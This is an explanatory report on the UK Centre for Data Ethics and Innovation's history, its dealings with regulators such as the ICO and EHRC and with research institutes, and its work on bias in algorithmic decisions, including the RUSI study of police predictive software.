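# The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and its relations with UK regulators, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute

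## What was the CDEI, and which bodies surrounded it?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was an advisory body inside the UK government. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) launched it in November 2018 to study how the country should govern data and artificial intelligence, and to advise ministers on changes. In 2023 it moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) in February 2024 and divided its work among other teams in January 2025. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026.

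The CDEI could not make rules, fine anyone or order a company to hand over documents. If it thought a lender or police force was using an algorithm badly, it had to persuade someone with the power to act, usually a minister or regulator. It also drew on research institutes that knew more than it did about particular technologies. Its history is therefore largely about its dealings with other organisations.

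### Why the government wanted an adviser

The 2017 Conservative manifesto made a commitment on data ethics, and the Chancellor promised money for the new centre in that year's Autumn Budget. Others had already asked for something similar, including the Royal Statistical Society, the Commons Science and Technology Committee, and the British Academy and Royal Society jointly. The government made its case most fully in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), which Matt Hancock, then digital secretary, issued in June.

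The department worried that an employer's software might reject a job applicant without explanation, that automated tools might reproduce unfairness in the criminal justice system, and that a few large companies could use the vast amounts of data they held to influence behaviour. The new Data Protection Act dealt with some of this, and financial regulation already had safeguards for algorithms in trading. But the department thought the UK still lacked a permanent way to identify gaps in the rules across all sectors.

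It gave the CDEI three functions. The first was to anticipate gaps in governance by reviewing existing regulation, consulting regulators and the public, and watching for new technologies. The second was to agree and set out best practice, for instance in codes of conduct, standards and frameworks for sharing data. The third was to advise on action, including changes to the law. The CDEI could also advise regulators, and the department named two that might want help: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority.

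The department said explicitly that the CDEI would not regulate. It argued that Britain already had regulators for the sectors that use data and AI, and that governance is often needed for a particular use of a technology rather than the technology itself. If filling a gap required a new legal power, that power should probably go to an existing regulator. Most respondents to the consultation agreed.

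The CDEI began without statutory powers. To advise on algorithms, it needed to know how companies and public bodies used them, but it had no right to that information and depended on what others chose to tell it. The department was aware of this problem, and the consultation suggested that a later, statutory version of the body might need a power to request information from businesses, regulators and government departments.

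The CDEI was given no powers. It was to be the "authoritative source of advice to government on the governance of data and AI", but its terms of reference did not require any department to consult it before acting or any regulator to follow its advice. Its authority would depend on the quality of its work and on ministers' willingness to listen.

### From draft to launch

The consultation ran for twelve weeks and drew more than 100 written responses. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the government's reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), on 20 November under a new digital secretary, Jeremy Wright. Respondents mostly supported the plan, though they disagreed about whether ethics or innovation mattered more. Some businesses thought the proposals focused too much on ethics. Charities and academics doubted that a body with close links to industry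 could challenge unethical practice. The department answered that ethics and innovation support each other, but conceded that the CDEI should watch for conflicts of interest, particularly over data sharing.

The department described its changes to the June draft as limited, but several affected the CDEI's independence and, on balance, left it slightly closer to ministers. Ministers undertook to answer substantive recommendations within six months, rather than annually as the draft had proposed. The draft had also expected the CDEI to report regularly to Parliament on whether the regulation of data and AI was adequate. The final terms replaced this with an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament. The chair also had to agree each year's work programme with the Secretary of State, a firmer requirement than the "dialogue" in the draft. The final terms removed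 the draft task of setting high-level ethical principles.

The government announced the board the same day in *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data firm Dr Foster, was chair, with eleven members on two-year terms. Several members came from neighbouring institutions. Luciano Floridi chaired the data ethics group of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and Adrian Weller was its programme director for AI. Dame Patricia Hodgson had chaired the communications regulator Ofcom. Two members sat on the House of Lords committee on AI. Ministers had already chosen the first two projects, on the use of data to shape what people see online and on bias in algorithmic decisions.

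### The neighbours

Some respondents warned the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport that the field was already complex and crowded, and many urged the CDEI not to duplicate work. They had reason to, because the government was creating three AI bodies at once: the CDEI, an AI Council of outside experts, and an Office for AI staffed by civil servants. The Council and the Office were responsible for carrying out the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 package of public and private support for the industry. Regulators and universities were also working on the subject, and the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable funder of research, had just announced the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada). The table also includes two bodies that became important to the CDEI later, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI).

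| Body | Founder | Money | Answered to | Powers | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Parliament, by a 1984 Act | Fees from organisations that handle personal data; some government grant | Parliament | Fines, audits, enforcement notices | Guidance and enforcement decisions |
| EHRC | Parliament, by the Equality Act 2006 | Government grant | Parliament and a sponsoring minister | Investigations, legal action | Guidance, inquiries, court cases |
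| The Turing | Five universities and a public research council, 2015 | Research grants, universities, partners | Its trustees and funders | None | Research in data science and AI |
| Ada | Nuffield Foundation, 2018 | Mainly the foundation | Its board and the foundation | None | Policy research, work with the public |
| RUSI | The Duke of Wellington, 1831 | Members, donors, research contracts | Its trustees | None | Defence and security research |
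| AI Council | Government, under the Sector Deal | Government | Ministers | None | Advice on AI strategy |
| Office for AI | DCMS and the business department | The two departments | Ministers in both | None over outside bodies | AI policy and coordination |

Only the ICO and the EHRC had powers of compulsion. Neither of the two 2018 documents mentions the EHRC, which is odd, because one of the CDEI's first two projects was about bias, and unlawful discrimination is the EHRC's field. The June consultation named the ICO, the Turing and Ada as organisations the CDEI would work closely with.

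On paper, the AI Council was responsible for the growth of the industry, the Office for AI ran policy within government, and the CDEI advised on governance. The boundaries were less clear in practice, because advice on governance also concerns growth. The CDEI's terms of reference required it to consider how its recommendations would affect Britain's attractiveness to investors.

To address crowding among these bodies, the government asked the CDEI to publish a strategy by spring 2019 setting out how it would work with other organisations, including the AI Council and the Office for AI. The strategy was also to list any memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of how two bodies intend to cooperate, without legal force. When choosing projects, the CDEI also had to consider why it should do the work rather than another body. Respondents had wanted the Office for AI and the AI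 Council to describe their own roles in relation to the CDEI too, but the government's response asked only the CDEI to explain how the bodies would work together.

### A promise of a statute

In its response, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport described the CDEI as an advisory committee of the department, staffed by the department's own civil servants, and called it "interim" and "pre-statutory". Some legal summaries wrongly say that the government launched it on a statutory footing, but no Act of Parliament had created it. In law, the CDEI resembled the Office for AI far more than the ICO.

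The department promised to put the CDEI on a statutory footing at the earliest appropriate opportunity, after a trial period to test the centre's functions, if the government could obtain the approvals and find time for a bill. It thought a statute would secure the CDEI's long-term credibility and effectiveness, and in June it had called a statutory footing "critical" to the centre's independence and authority. An Act would have given the CDEI a legal existence and duties that ministers could not remove by themselves, but Parliament never passed one. Respondents largely supported both the statute and the trial period. They agreed less on what powers the statute should confer, and a few feared that another statutory body would confuse matters.

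Ministers and officials could therefore reshape the CDEI without legislation, and they began with its outside board. In the original design, staff reported directly to the board. By 2021 the board was advisory, and its last chair, the machine learning professor Neil Lawrence, held the post on an interim basis. In September 2023 the CDEI's blog post *Championing responsible innovation* announced that the members' terms had ended. Marion Oswald, a member, called this a "disbanding" and hoped that the CDEI would keep its distinct identity. The CDEI said it would keep seeking expert views "in an agile way", but it announced no successor board.

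The CDEI was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on 6 February 2024. The UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) describes the unit as a directorate, which is a division of a department with no separate legal existence. According to the notice, its role was to develop tools and techniques that help organisations adopt AI responsibly, whereas the CDEI's original role was to find gaps in the law and tell ministers about them.

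Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) reproduces a written answer of 20 October 2025 from Ian Murray, a DSIT minister. Murray said that the renaming had not changed the unit's remit, but that its functions had evolved between 2018 and 2025. This seems fair but incomplete. The unit began moving towards practical tools well before February 2024, so the new name described work it was already doing. The projects for which the CDEI thanked its departing board included a standard for public bodies to publish details of their algorithms, and prizes for technologies that protect privacy.

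### Dispersal

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit had about 33 full-time staff by the end of March 2024, and DSIT broke it up ten months later. The unit's closing blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), lists where its work went. Work on responsible use of AI in the public sector, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies moved to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government's shared digital services. Work on AI assurance (methods of checking that AI systems do what their makers claim) moved to a new AI Opportunities Unit, as did the Manchester Prize, an innovation competition. The team that studied public attitudes joined DSIT's Digital Inclusion team.

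Murray complicated this account slightly. On 20 October 2025 the minister told Parliament that parts of the RTA's work now sat in GDS. In a second answer on Parallel Parliament, dated the following day, Murray said that there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of GDS, and that DSIT had disbanded the unit "as a distinct directorate". The two answers are compatible if the second means only that no single team in GDS does what the RTA did. The unit stated in its own post that some of its people and projects went to GDS.

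Responsibilities moved again when the government abolished DSIT on 20 July 2026. GDS went to an enlarged DCMS, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet published two days later. *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, from Privacy Laws & Business, reports that DCMS is also responsible for digital inclusion. If the staff moved with their teams, two of the three parts of the CDEI are back in DCMS, which founded it.

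AI assurance is harder to trace because the fact sheet mentions neither it nor the AI Opportunities Unit. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that AI growth, investment and infrastructure went to the enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Those responsibilities most closely match the Opportunities Unit's purpose, so this department is the most likely to have taken on assurance. This is not certain, because overall AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office and ministers admitted in a letter to MPs in September that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that they expected to settle the remaining transfers by the end of that month.

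The public sector work has a different difficulty, because the Cabinet Office now leads on getting the civil service to use AI, while the former CDEI work on using it responsibly went with GDS to DCMS. When DSIT dispersed the unit in January 2025, it said this would put these specialists close to the people driving adoption. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop points out that the new AI minister works across two departments, neither of which hosts GDS.

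## How did the CDEI work with the ICO and the EHRC?

The ICO enforces data protection law and the EHRC enforces the Equality Act 2010, the two sets of laws that matter most when an algorithm treats someone unfairly. The CDEI could enforce neither, so it needed both regulators to take up its advice. They had reasons to want its help, but the ICO was also an official adviser to government, and the new centre might intrude on that role.

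### What the ICO asked for

On 30 August 2018, Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, replied to the government's consultation. In *The Information Commissioner's response* (2018), she welcomed the decision that the CDEI would not regulate. She also reminded the department that section 115 of the Data Protection Act 2018 gave the ICO its own duty to advise government on protecting people's rights over their data. Denham wanted the CDEI to complement that work without duplicating it, and to consult the ICO on recommendations while drafting them.

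Denham also suggested that the CDEI could be most useful on long-term foresight and on ethical problems that data protection law does not cover. The law already rests on ethical ideas such as fairness and transparency, but a company might anonymise its data completely, so that the law no longer applies, and still use the data in ways that greatly affect people. Other items on the CDEI's planned list were already partly the responsibility of the ICO, which had a duty to approve codes of conduct under data protection law and was preparing a statutory code on data sharing.

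Denham was more cautious about giving the CDEI legal powers. The CDEI had no power to request information. The ICO, the regulator closest to the CDEI's work, worried that such a power could conflict with its own and affect its investigations. It wanted the government to add powers only after some experience of how the CDEI worked and a formal consultation.

Denham also proposed that the two bodies and the advertising regulator jointly run a citizens' jury on the use of data analytics in political campaigns. The ICO thought a memorandum of understanding might be useful too, since an established relationship would help the two bodies give businesses consistent guidance. They did not sign one for more than five years.

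### The assurance role

In February 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, proposed a clearer job for the CDEI. The committee had decided that Britain did not need a dedicated AI regulator. Most contributors to its inquiry thought a single regulator impractical, as Legal Futures reported in *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*. Existing regulators would have to deal with AI in their own fields anyway, and a new one would inevitably overlap with them.

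The committee instead recommended a "regulatory assurance body" that would look for gaps between regulators, such as a use of AI that nobody was checking, and advise regulators and ministers, but not enforce anything. The government had already intended the CDEI to do this. The committee agreed, but wanted ministers to clarify the CDEI's overall purpose quickly and then make it an independent statutory body.

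Ministers took fifteen months to reply. In DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), they neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. They said the CDEI might monitor AI and public attitudes to it, work with partner organisations, and test technical solutions. To identify regulatory gaps, they pointed to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority had formed. The forum was a weak substitute because it dealt with digital markets, whereas the committee was concerned with public services, and because the EHRC was not one of the forum's founders.

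The government did not give a definite answer until February 2024, when DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards* (2024) stated that other "central functions" of government now held the assurance role. These included a team to monitor AI risks, a steering committee of officials and regulators, and a review of gaps in regulators' powers. The government had also set aside £10 million to improve regulators' capabilities. By then the CDEI mainly developed practical tools, but it still gave regulators "some support".

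DSIT told the committee that its approach remained in line with the 2020 recommendation. The decision not to create an AI regulator did follow that recommendation. But the committee had wanted an independent body to do the assurance work, and ministers left that work with officials in central government.

### The bias review

The CDEI dealt with the two regulators' responsibilities most fully in its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*. The Chancellor had announced the review in the October 2018 Budget, and the CDEI published it in November 2020 after the pandemic delayed it. By then an outcry over that summer's school exam results had made algorithms a national controversy. The CDEI's polling suggested the outcry changed opinion only slightly. Awareness that organisations use algorithms to support decisions about people rose from 57% before August to 62% in October. Among those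 who were aware, opposition in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm rose from 19% to 23%.

The review covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The CDEI focused on decisions that could considerably affect someone's life, and it examined bias rather than other kinds of unfairness, such as arbitrary treatment. It found that lenders had long experience with data and a clear lead regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Recruiters were adopting algorithmic tools quickly without a consistent understanding of how to use them well. Councils were mostly at an early stage.

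The hardest problem for the ICO and the EHRC was that the laws they enforced overlapped. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool unfairly rejects women or Black applicants needs data on applicants' sex and race. The CDEI found that some organisations did not collect this data because they wrongly believed that data protection law prevented it. If the employer finds a bias, some technical methods of correcting it may be unlawful positive discrimination. The employer therefore needs consistent advice on both laws, but in 2020 there was little guidance or case law on discrimination by algorithms.

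The CDEI thought that better guidance and enforcement could deal with most of this. It saw no need "at this stage" for a specialised regulator or new primary legislation, though it expected that Parliament would eventually have to look at the law again. It made 17 recommendations, and these mattered most to its relations with the regulators:

- The government should issue guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms, including the collection of data on protected characteristics and the legality of methods for reducing bias. If guidance was not enough, it should consider amending the Act.
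- The EHRC should make sure it had the capacity to investigate algorithmic discrimination, if necessary by moving resources from other work.
- The ICO should find out why recruiters were not consistently applying its existing guidance.
- Regulators should coordinate their enforcement, for instance through joint guidance and joint investigations.
- The government should require all public sector organisations to publish information about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about individuals.

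The CDEI also thought someone had to coordinate all this and check on progress. It suggested central government, an existing regulator or itself, and left the choice to ministers.

### What the review led to

Before the review came out, the Committee on Standards in Public Life had asked the EHRC to write equality guidance for public bodies with the CDEI and the Turing. The three held initial meetings in February 2020, but the work then stopped. The UK government's *Appendix A* (2021), a 5 July update on the review, reported that the EHRC was consulting the other two on a draft and intended to publish it that September.

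The EHRC published the guidance on 1 September 2022, a year later than planned. Its announcement, *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (2022), does not mention the CDEI or the Turing, so it is hard to tell how much either influenced the final text.

The guidance dealt largely with the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check facial recognition software for bias, even though there was no evidence that the software was biased. The duty covers private organisations only when they carry out public functions, so the guidance was less useful to private employers and banks, which dominated two of the review's four sectors.

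Besides writing guidance, the EHRC announced that it would examine how about 30 local authorities used AI, and it supported a taxi driver's race discrimination claim over Uber's use of facial recognition. By March 2025 it had also produced guidance with the ICO and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on the equality duty and data protection, according to a presentation by Ali-Adib (2025), an EHRC solicitor. The CDEI had asked for this kind of joint guidance.

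But the EHRC had little money for more investigations. It made AI a priority in its plan for 2022 to 2025, but its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the EHRC had also taken on new duties. The CDEI had recommended that the EHRC build its capacity, but only ministers could increase its grant.

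The recommendation on transparency had a clearer result. The CDEI and the Central Digital and Data Office, a unit in the Cabinet Office, developed and piloted transparency measures together. The government then launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies publish how and why they use an algorithm. In February 2024 it announced that all government departments would have to use the standard, with plans to extend the requirement to the wider public sector over time. This came more than three years after the review and did not yet cover councils or police forces, although the CDEI had studied both.

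The CDEI, the ICO and the EHRC also worked together on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which was under way in early 2024. It supported new ways of dealing with bias in AI systems, including bias that comes from people and institutions rather than statistics. This matched the review's argument that organisations should examine the whole decision-making process, not only the algorithm.

### The working group and the missing course

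The CDEI also met regulators in a larger forum, the Regulators and AI Working Group. In 2021 the group had 32 members, including the CDEI, the Office for AI, the ICO and other regulators. Ministers planned a smaller sub-group, chaired by the ICO and with the CDEI and the Turing as active members, to look for gaps and consider what training regulators needed. In December 2022 the ICO (2022) said that it chaired the working group and that the group had 27 UK regulatory authorities as members.

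A House of Lords committee on AI wanted the ICO to create a training course for regulators' staff by July 2021, with help from the CDEI, the Office for AI and the Turing. It also wanted the Office for AI to monitor how many regulators took up the course. DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in February, said only that the sub-group's work "may" lead to such a course. By May the four bodies had agreed to develop and roll out training together. In July, the month of the Lords' deadline, the government was still reporting this agreement.

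The course probably never ran in the form the Lords wanted. DSIT's 2024 update listed other measures to improve regulators' skills but did not mention it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), which the Office for AI commissioned, suggests that regulators still needed such training. It drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and found that many regulators were at an early stage with AI. They commonly lacked skills and money and did not coordinate enough, and interviewees thought that shared training would help.

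Aitken and colleagues proposed a permanent hub where regulators could pool expertise. It would train staff, map risks, look for gaps in regulation and watch for new developments. Much of this resembled the assurance role that the standards committee had wanted for the CDEI two years earlier. But the interviewees wanted a politically independent host, which ruled out a unit inside a government department. The study described a suitable host as an established centre of excellence in AI with links across the research community, which fitted the Turing fairly well. The researchers worked there, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the regulators' wish for independence was reasonable.

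### Two memoranda

The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the EHRC has a version date of 27 January 2023, and the two bodies signed it that February. The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the CDEI followed ten months later. The two documents share much of their wording, but a few terms differ.

| | ICO and EHRC | ICO and CDEI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1 and 14 February 2023 | 20 and 22 December 2023 |
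| Meetings | When appropriate | Quarterly, at senior level |
| Advice | Each may advise the other | ICO may advise on CDEI projects, reports and guidance; each advises the other as appropriate |
| Alerts about possible breaches of the law | In both directions | From the CDEI to the ICO |
| Review | Every two years | Every two years |
| Legally binding | No | No |

The alerts went only from the CDEI to the ICO, because the CDEI had no laws to enforce. The CDEI could choose whether to send them, which was probably sensible, since it relied on organisations to show it their systems voluntarily, and fewer would have done so if it had been obliged to report them.

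The law also made it easier for the CDEI to give the ICO information than to receive it from the ICO. Under section 131 of the Data Protection Act, other legal restrictions do not prevent a body from giving the Information Commissioner information that the Commissioner needs. Under section 132, the ICO could share unpublished information that it had obtained through its work about an identifiable person or business with the CDEI only on certain grounds, such as the public interest or the needs of its own functions. Even then, it had to consider whether the CDEI could manage without the information and, for personal data, whether an anonymised version would be enough. The ICO could compel companies to explain their algorithms, but the memorandum did not give the CDEI general access to what the ICO learned.

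The memorandum came too late to make much difference. The government renamed the CDEI less than seven weeks after the second signature and broke up the renamed unit about eleven months after that. That left time for only a few of the quarterly meetings, and the first two-yearly review would have been due in December 2025, when the unit no longer existed. The ICO had suggested a memorandum in 2018 as a way to start the relationship, but the two bodies worked together for years without one.

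### The return of the single regulator

By 2026 at least 13 UK regulators had responsibilities relating to AI and none dealt only with AI, according to Computer Weekly. Among them, the ICO, the EHRC and Ofcom gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that Ofcom spoke to the ICO very regularly and shared an office with it. He also mentioned a "one-off project" with the EHRC on fairness in AI, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

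Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which nobody would leave without a specific regulator. She asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product. Stephenson and William Malcolm of the ICO said their organisations could not. Malcolm thought the ICO otherwise had the powers it needed over personal data. Stephenson wanted the government first to fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work, but accepted that some areas, including social security, might need more regulation. Stephenson said the tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and that 63% of those it identified had not left permanently.

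The committee favoured a new regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, it concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) says that the report contains 20 recommendations and would require some high-risk systems to get approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), describes an independent statutory body that would monitor harms, receive concerns about AI, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

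This reversed the advice of 2020, when both the standards committee and the CDEI thought existing regulators were sufficient. The standards committee had been looking at public services and the CDEI at bias, whereas the Joint Committee also considered the companies that develop AI models. It found that existing laws apply mainly when someone uses a system, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. An assurance body like the one proposed for the CDEI could have pointed this out, but it could not have stopped a release.

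The standards committee's worry about overlap still applies, because a new regulator would share much of its remit with the ICO and the EHRC. Breeze suggested in February that a coordinating body could delegate matters to regulators with the right expertise. This might work for an AI system used in one sector, but it is harder for a general-purpose model used in every sector.

The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, but it had not appeared when campaigners wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that month. They asked for an AI Bill and an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold AI developers and users to account. The Open Rights Group published their letter on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

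## What came of the RUSI study of police algorithms?

In 2019 the CDEI commissioned the think tank RUSI to study whether the predictive software that police forces were developing could be biased. The CDEI planned to use the findings in its bias review and in a code of practice that it would write with the police for trialling such software. RUSI said the CDEI would circulate a draft code for consultation that September. RUSI's researchers kept roughly to the timetable, but the CDEI took two years longer and produced guidance instead of a code.

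### The tools

Alexander Babuta, a research fellow at RUSI, and Marion Oswald, a law academic at Northumbria University, wrote both of the study's papers. *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, published in September 2019, concentrated on two kinds of tool. Predictive mapping uses past crime data to estimate where crime is most likely to happen soon, so that a force can send patrols there. Individual risk assessment estimates how likely a particular person is to offend.

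The evidence for mapping was fairly good. In UK field trials, the software was about twice as likely as analysts using traditional methods to predict the location of a future crime, but many forces had only run short trials. The CDEI later reported that 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using or developing mapping systems.

Durham Constabulary had the best-known tool for assessing individuals, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It classifies people by how likely they are to commit a violent or non-violent offence in the next two years. It uses a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of questions. Durham's officers used the result to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a voluntary scheme that tries to deal with the causes of offending without taking people to court. In Avon and Somerset, neighbourhood officers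 could use their mobile devices to look up a risk profile of every registered offender in the area, and the force recalculated the profiles daily.

Babuta and Oswald were less sure that these individual tools worked. In controlled studies, statistical forecasts usually beat unstructured human judgement, but a tool can be accurate about a group and still be wrong about many people in it. Rare crimes are especially hard to predict. Predictions are also difficult to check once the police have acted on them. If officers intervene with someone rated high-risk who then commits no crime, nobody can tell whether the intervention worked or the prediction was wrong.

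### How biased records produce biased predictions

Predictive mapping is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, each have 100 drug offences a year, and the police patrol A twice as heavily as B. The numbers are invented, but Babuta and Oswald described the mechanism.

1. Officers find offences roughly in proportion to the time they spend looking. They record 40 in A and 20 in B.
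2. The force trains its software on these records, which leave out every offence that officers missed. The software therefore estimates that A has twice as much drug crime as B.
3. The force follows the estimate and keeps two-thirds of its patrols in A. The next year's records again show 40 offences and 20, which seems to confirm the forecast.
4. If the force decides to concentrate on the worst area and gives A three-quarters of its patrols, officers record 45 offences there and 15 in B. The software now estimates that A has three times as much drug crime, although the true figures are still equal.

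In effect, the software predicts where the police will go rather than where crime will happen. One officer told the researchers that this can become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" even if no officer discriminates. The effect should be weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report.

If software sends more officers to one area than another, and more Black people live there, the force will police Black residents more heavily even though the software has no data on race. Tools that score individuals can have the same fault, because a home address or the number of times someone has been stopped and searched can stand in for ethnicity. The CDEI cited Home Office figures showing that Black people were 9.7 times as likely as white people to be stopped and searched. Poorer people also tend to use public services more, so the police may hold more data about them, which may lead a tool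 to rate them as riskier.

### Bias outside the data

Babuta and Oswald did not think better data would solve everything. They used "bias" to cover both unlawful discrimination and unjustified worse treatment of any group, whether or not the law specifically protects it. They also counted a decision as biased if it was or appeared unfairly skewed, for instance because an officer had in effect already made it.

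These kinds of bias can enter before anyone writes code. A force might choose to predict low-level nuisance crime, which would direct attention to poor neighbourhoods, or define a "gang" in a way that fits only one ethnic group. Special government funds for digital projects also gave forces a reason to prefer software to other solutions.

Bias can also enter when an officer reads the result. An officer may trust a score too much and ignore other relevant information, or distrust it and fall back on prejudice. One of the officers interviewed said that "professional judgement might just be another word for bias". Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, was more optimistic. According to the CDEI, she argued that police officers may be better than many professionals at treating an algorithm sceptically, because weighing evidence is so basic to their work. This is plausible but would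 need testing with officers using a real tool under time pressure.

Some critics argued that discussing bias was a distraction, because trying to "fix" a system's data can draw attention away from whether the police should use the system at all. Babuta and Oswald acknowledged this argument. They also noted that forces wanted these tools partly because of budget cuts, and that a force with more officers might not need them. But they did not assess the legal basis for predictive tools or the merits of allocating police resources by risk, so their study does little to answer people who object to predictive policing in principle.

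### What the second paper proposed

Babuta and Oswald's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales* followed in February 2020. It drew on interviews, focus groups and roundtables with 69 people, including senior police officers, officials, lawyers, academics, regulators and campaigners. The study did not cover facial recognition and other biometric technology, covert surveillance or digital forensics.

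The main finding was that people across law enforcement were worried about the lack of official national guidance on algorithms and wanted it urgently. One officer described the existing arrangements as a "patchwork quilt" of tools that forces built to different standards. Babuta and Oswald wanted guidance that would set out a standard process for developing, testing and monitoring any tool, instead of detailed rules for each type of technology.

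The RUSI study divided the work among several bodies, according to Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* (2020) and Computer Weekly. It gave the largest share to the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces.

| Body | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| NPCC and Home Office, with the College of Policing | Produce national guidelines |
| Police inspectorate | Inspect forces' compliance, with advice from a group that draws on ICO and EHRC expertise |
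| NPCC and Association of Police and Crime Commissioners | Set up a coordinating group to keep a national catalogue of algorithms that inform operational decisions |
| Each force | Assess a project's legality, accuracy, effectiveness and risk of discrimination before it starts |
| Forces and police and crime commissioners | Consider sharing regional ethics committees, since one for each force might cost too much |
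| Software developers | Make their products fully auditable |

Oswald, who helped propose more police ethics committees, chaired the one for West Midlands Police. The experience was useful but may also have made the model look more attractive. Ian Dyson, who led on information management for the NPCC, welcomed the paper and said police chiefs recognised the need for guidelines.

The study could not show how biased police algorithms were, because the researchers did not test any deployed software. They asked people about the tools and sent freedom of information requests to every force in England and Wales. To find out whether HART's predictions were wrong more often for Black suspects than for white ones, for example, they would have had to compare those predictions with what people in each group later did. Babuta and Oswald said they had too little evidence to judge how far bias occurred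 in practice, or whether American findings of racial bias applied in Britain, and they called for more empirical research.

### The bias review and the Home Office

The CDEI based the policing chapter of its November 2020 review largely on the RUSI study. It found very few algorithmic tools in operation, and no single body with the power and money to take charge of them. Every force in England and Wales had an ethics committee, but they lacked the resources to examine digital projects.

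The CDEI also wrote that there was "no current evidence" of racial bias in British police algorithms. This is true but could easily mislead, because RUSI had found that nobody had enough evidence to tell. The CDEI did say that the risk was real and that researchers should measure the bias in police data.

Its own example, the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, gave good reason for concern. The Matrix was a database meant to identify people at risk of committing or suffering gang violence. Amnesty International complained in 2018 that it contained a disproportionate number of Black boys and young men, some of whom the police kept on it without good evidence. The ICO found that the force had broken data protection law. After the Mayor of London ordered an overhaul, the share of people added who were of Black African Caribbean background fell from 82.8% in 2018 to 66% in 2019.

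The review advised forces to treat an algorithm's output as police intelligence and attach a rating of its uncertainty. Its one recommendation to government on policing was that the Home Office should define clear roles for the national policing bodies and make sure they had the expertise and authority to set standards. The review said the Home Office should start by supporting the guidance that the NPCC and others were already developing. RUSI agreed that central government had to support the policing bodies.

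It is unclear how the Home Office answered this recommendation. In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee was still "taken aback" by how many AI tools the justice system used without proper oversight, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022). In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022), Home Office minister Lord Sharpe said the government had replied to the committee in June.

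### What happened to the code

By February 2020 the CDEI was calling its document an "Ethics Framework" instead of a code. In *What next for police technology and ethics?* (2020), it said the framework could contribute to national guidelines. The CDEI wanted the framework partly to encourage innovation. It was concerned that some forces had said they were afraid to adopt new tools because they did not understand the legal position. In November it said it had tested the draft on a small group from police forces, universities and civil society, and would release it more widely after the review.

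The RUSI study led to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* (October 2021). The guidance takes a project team through five stages, from identifying the problem to deploying and monitoring a tool. At the first stage, the senior officer responsible has to ask whether there is clear evidence that a data-driven approach would be better than a non-technological one. The team should also ask whether some groups are over-represented in the data, and what would happen if accuracy varied between demographic groups. These questions address many of Babuta and Oswald's concerns.

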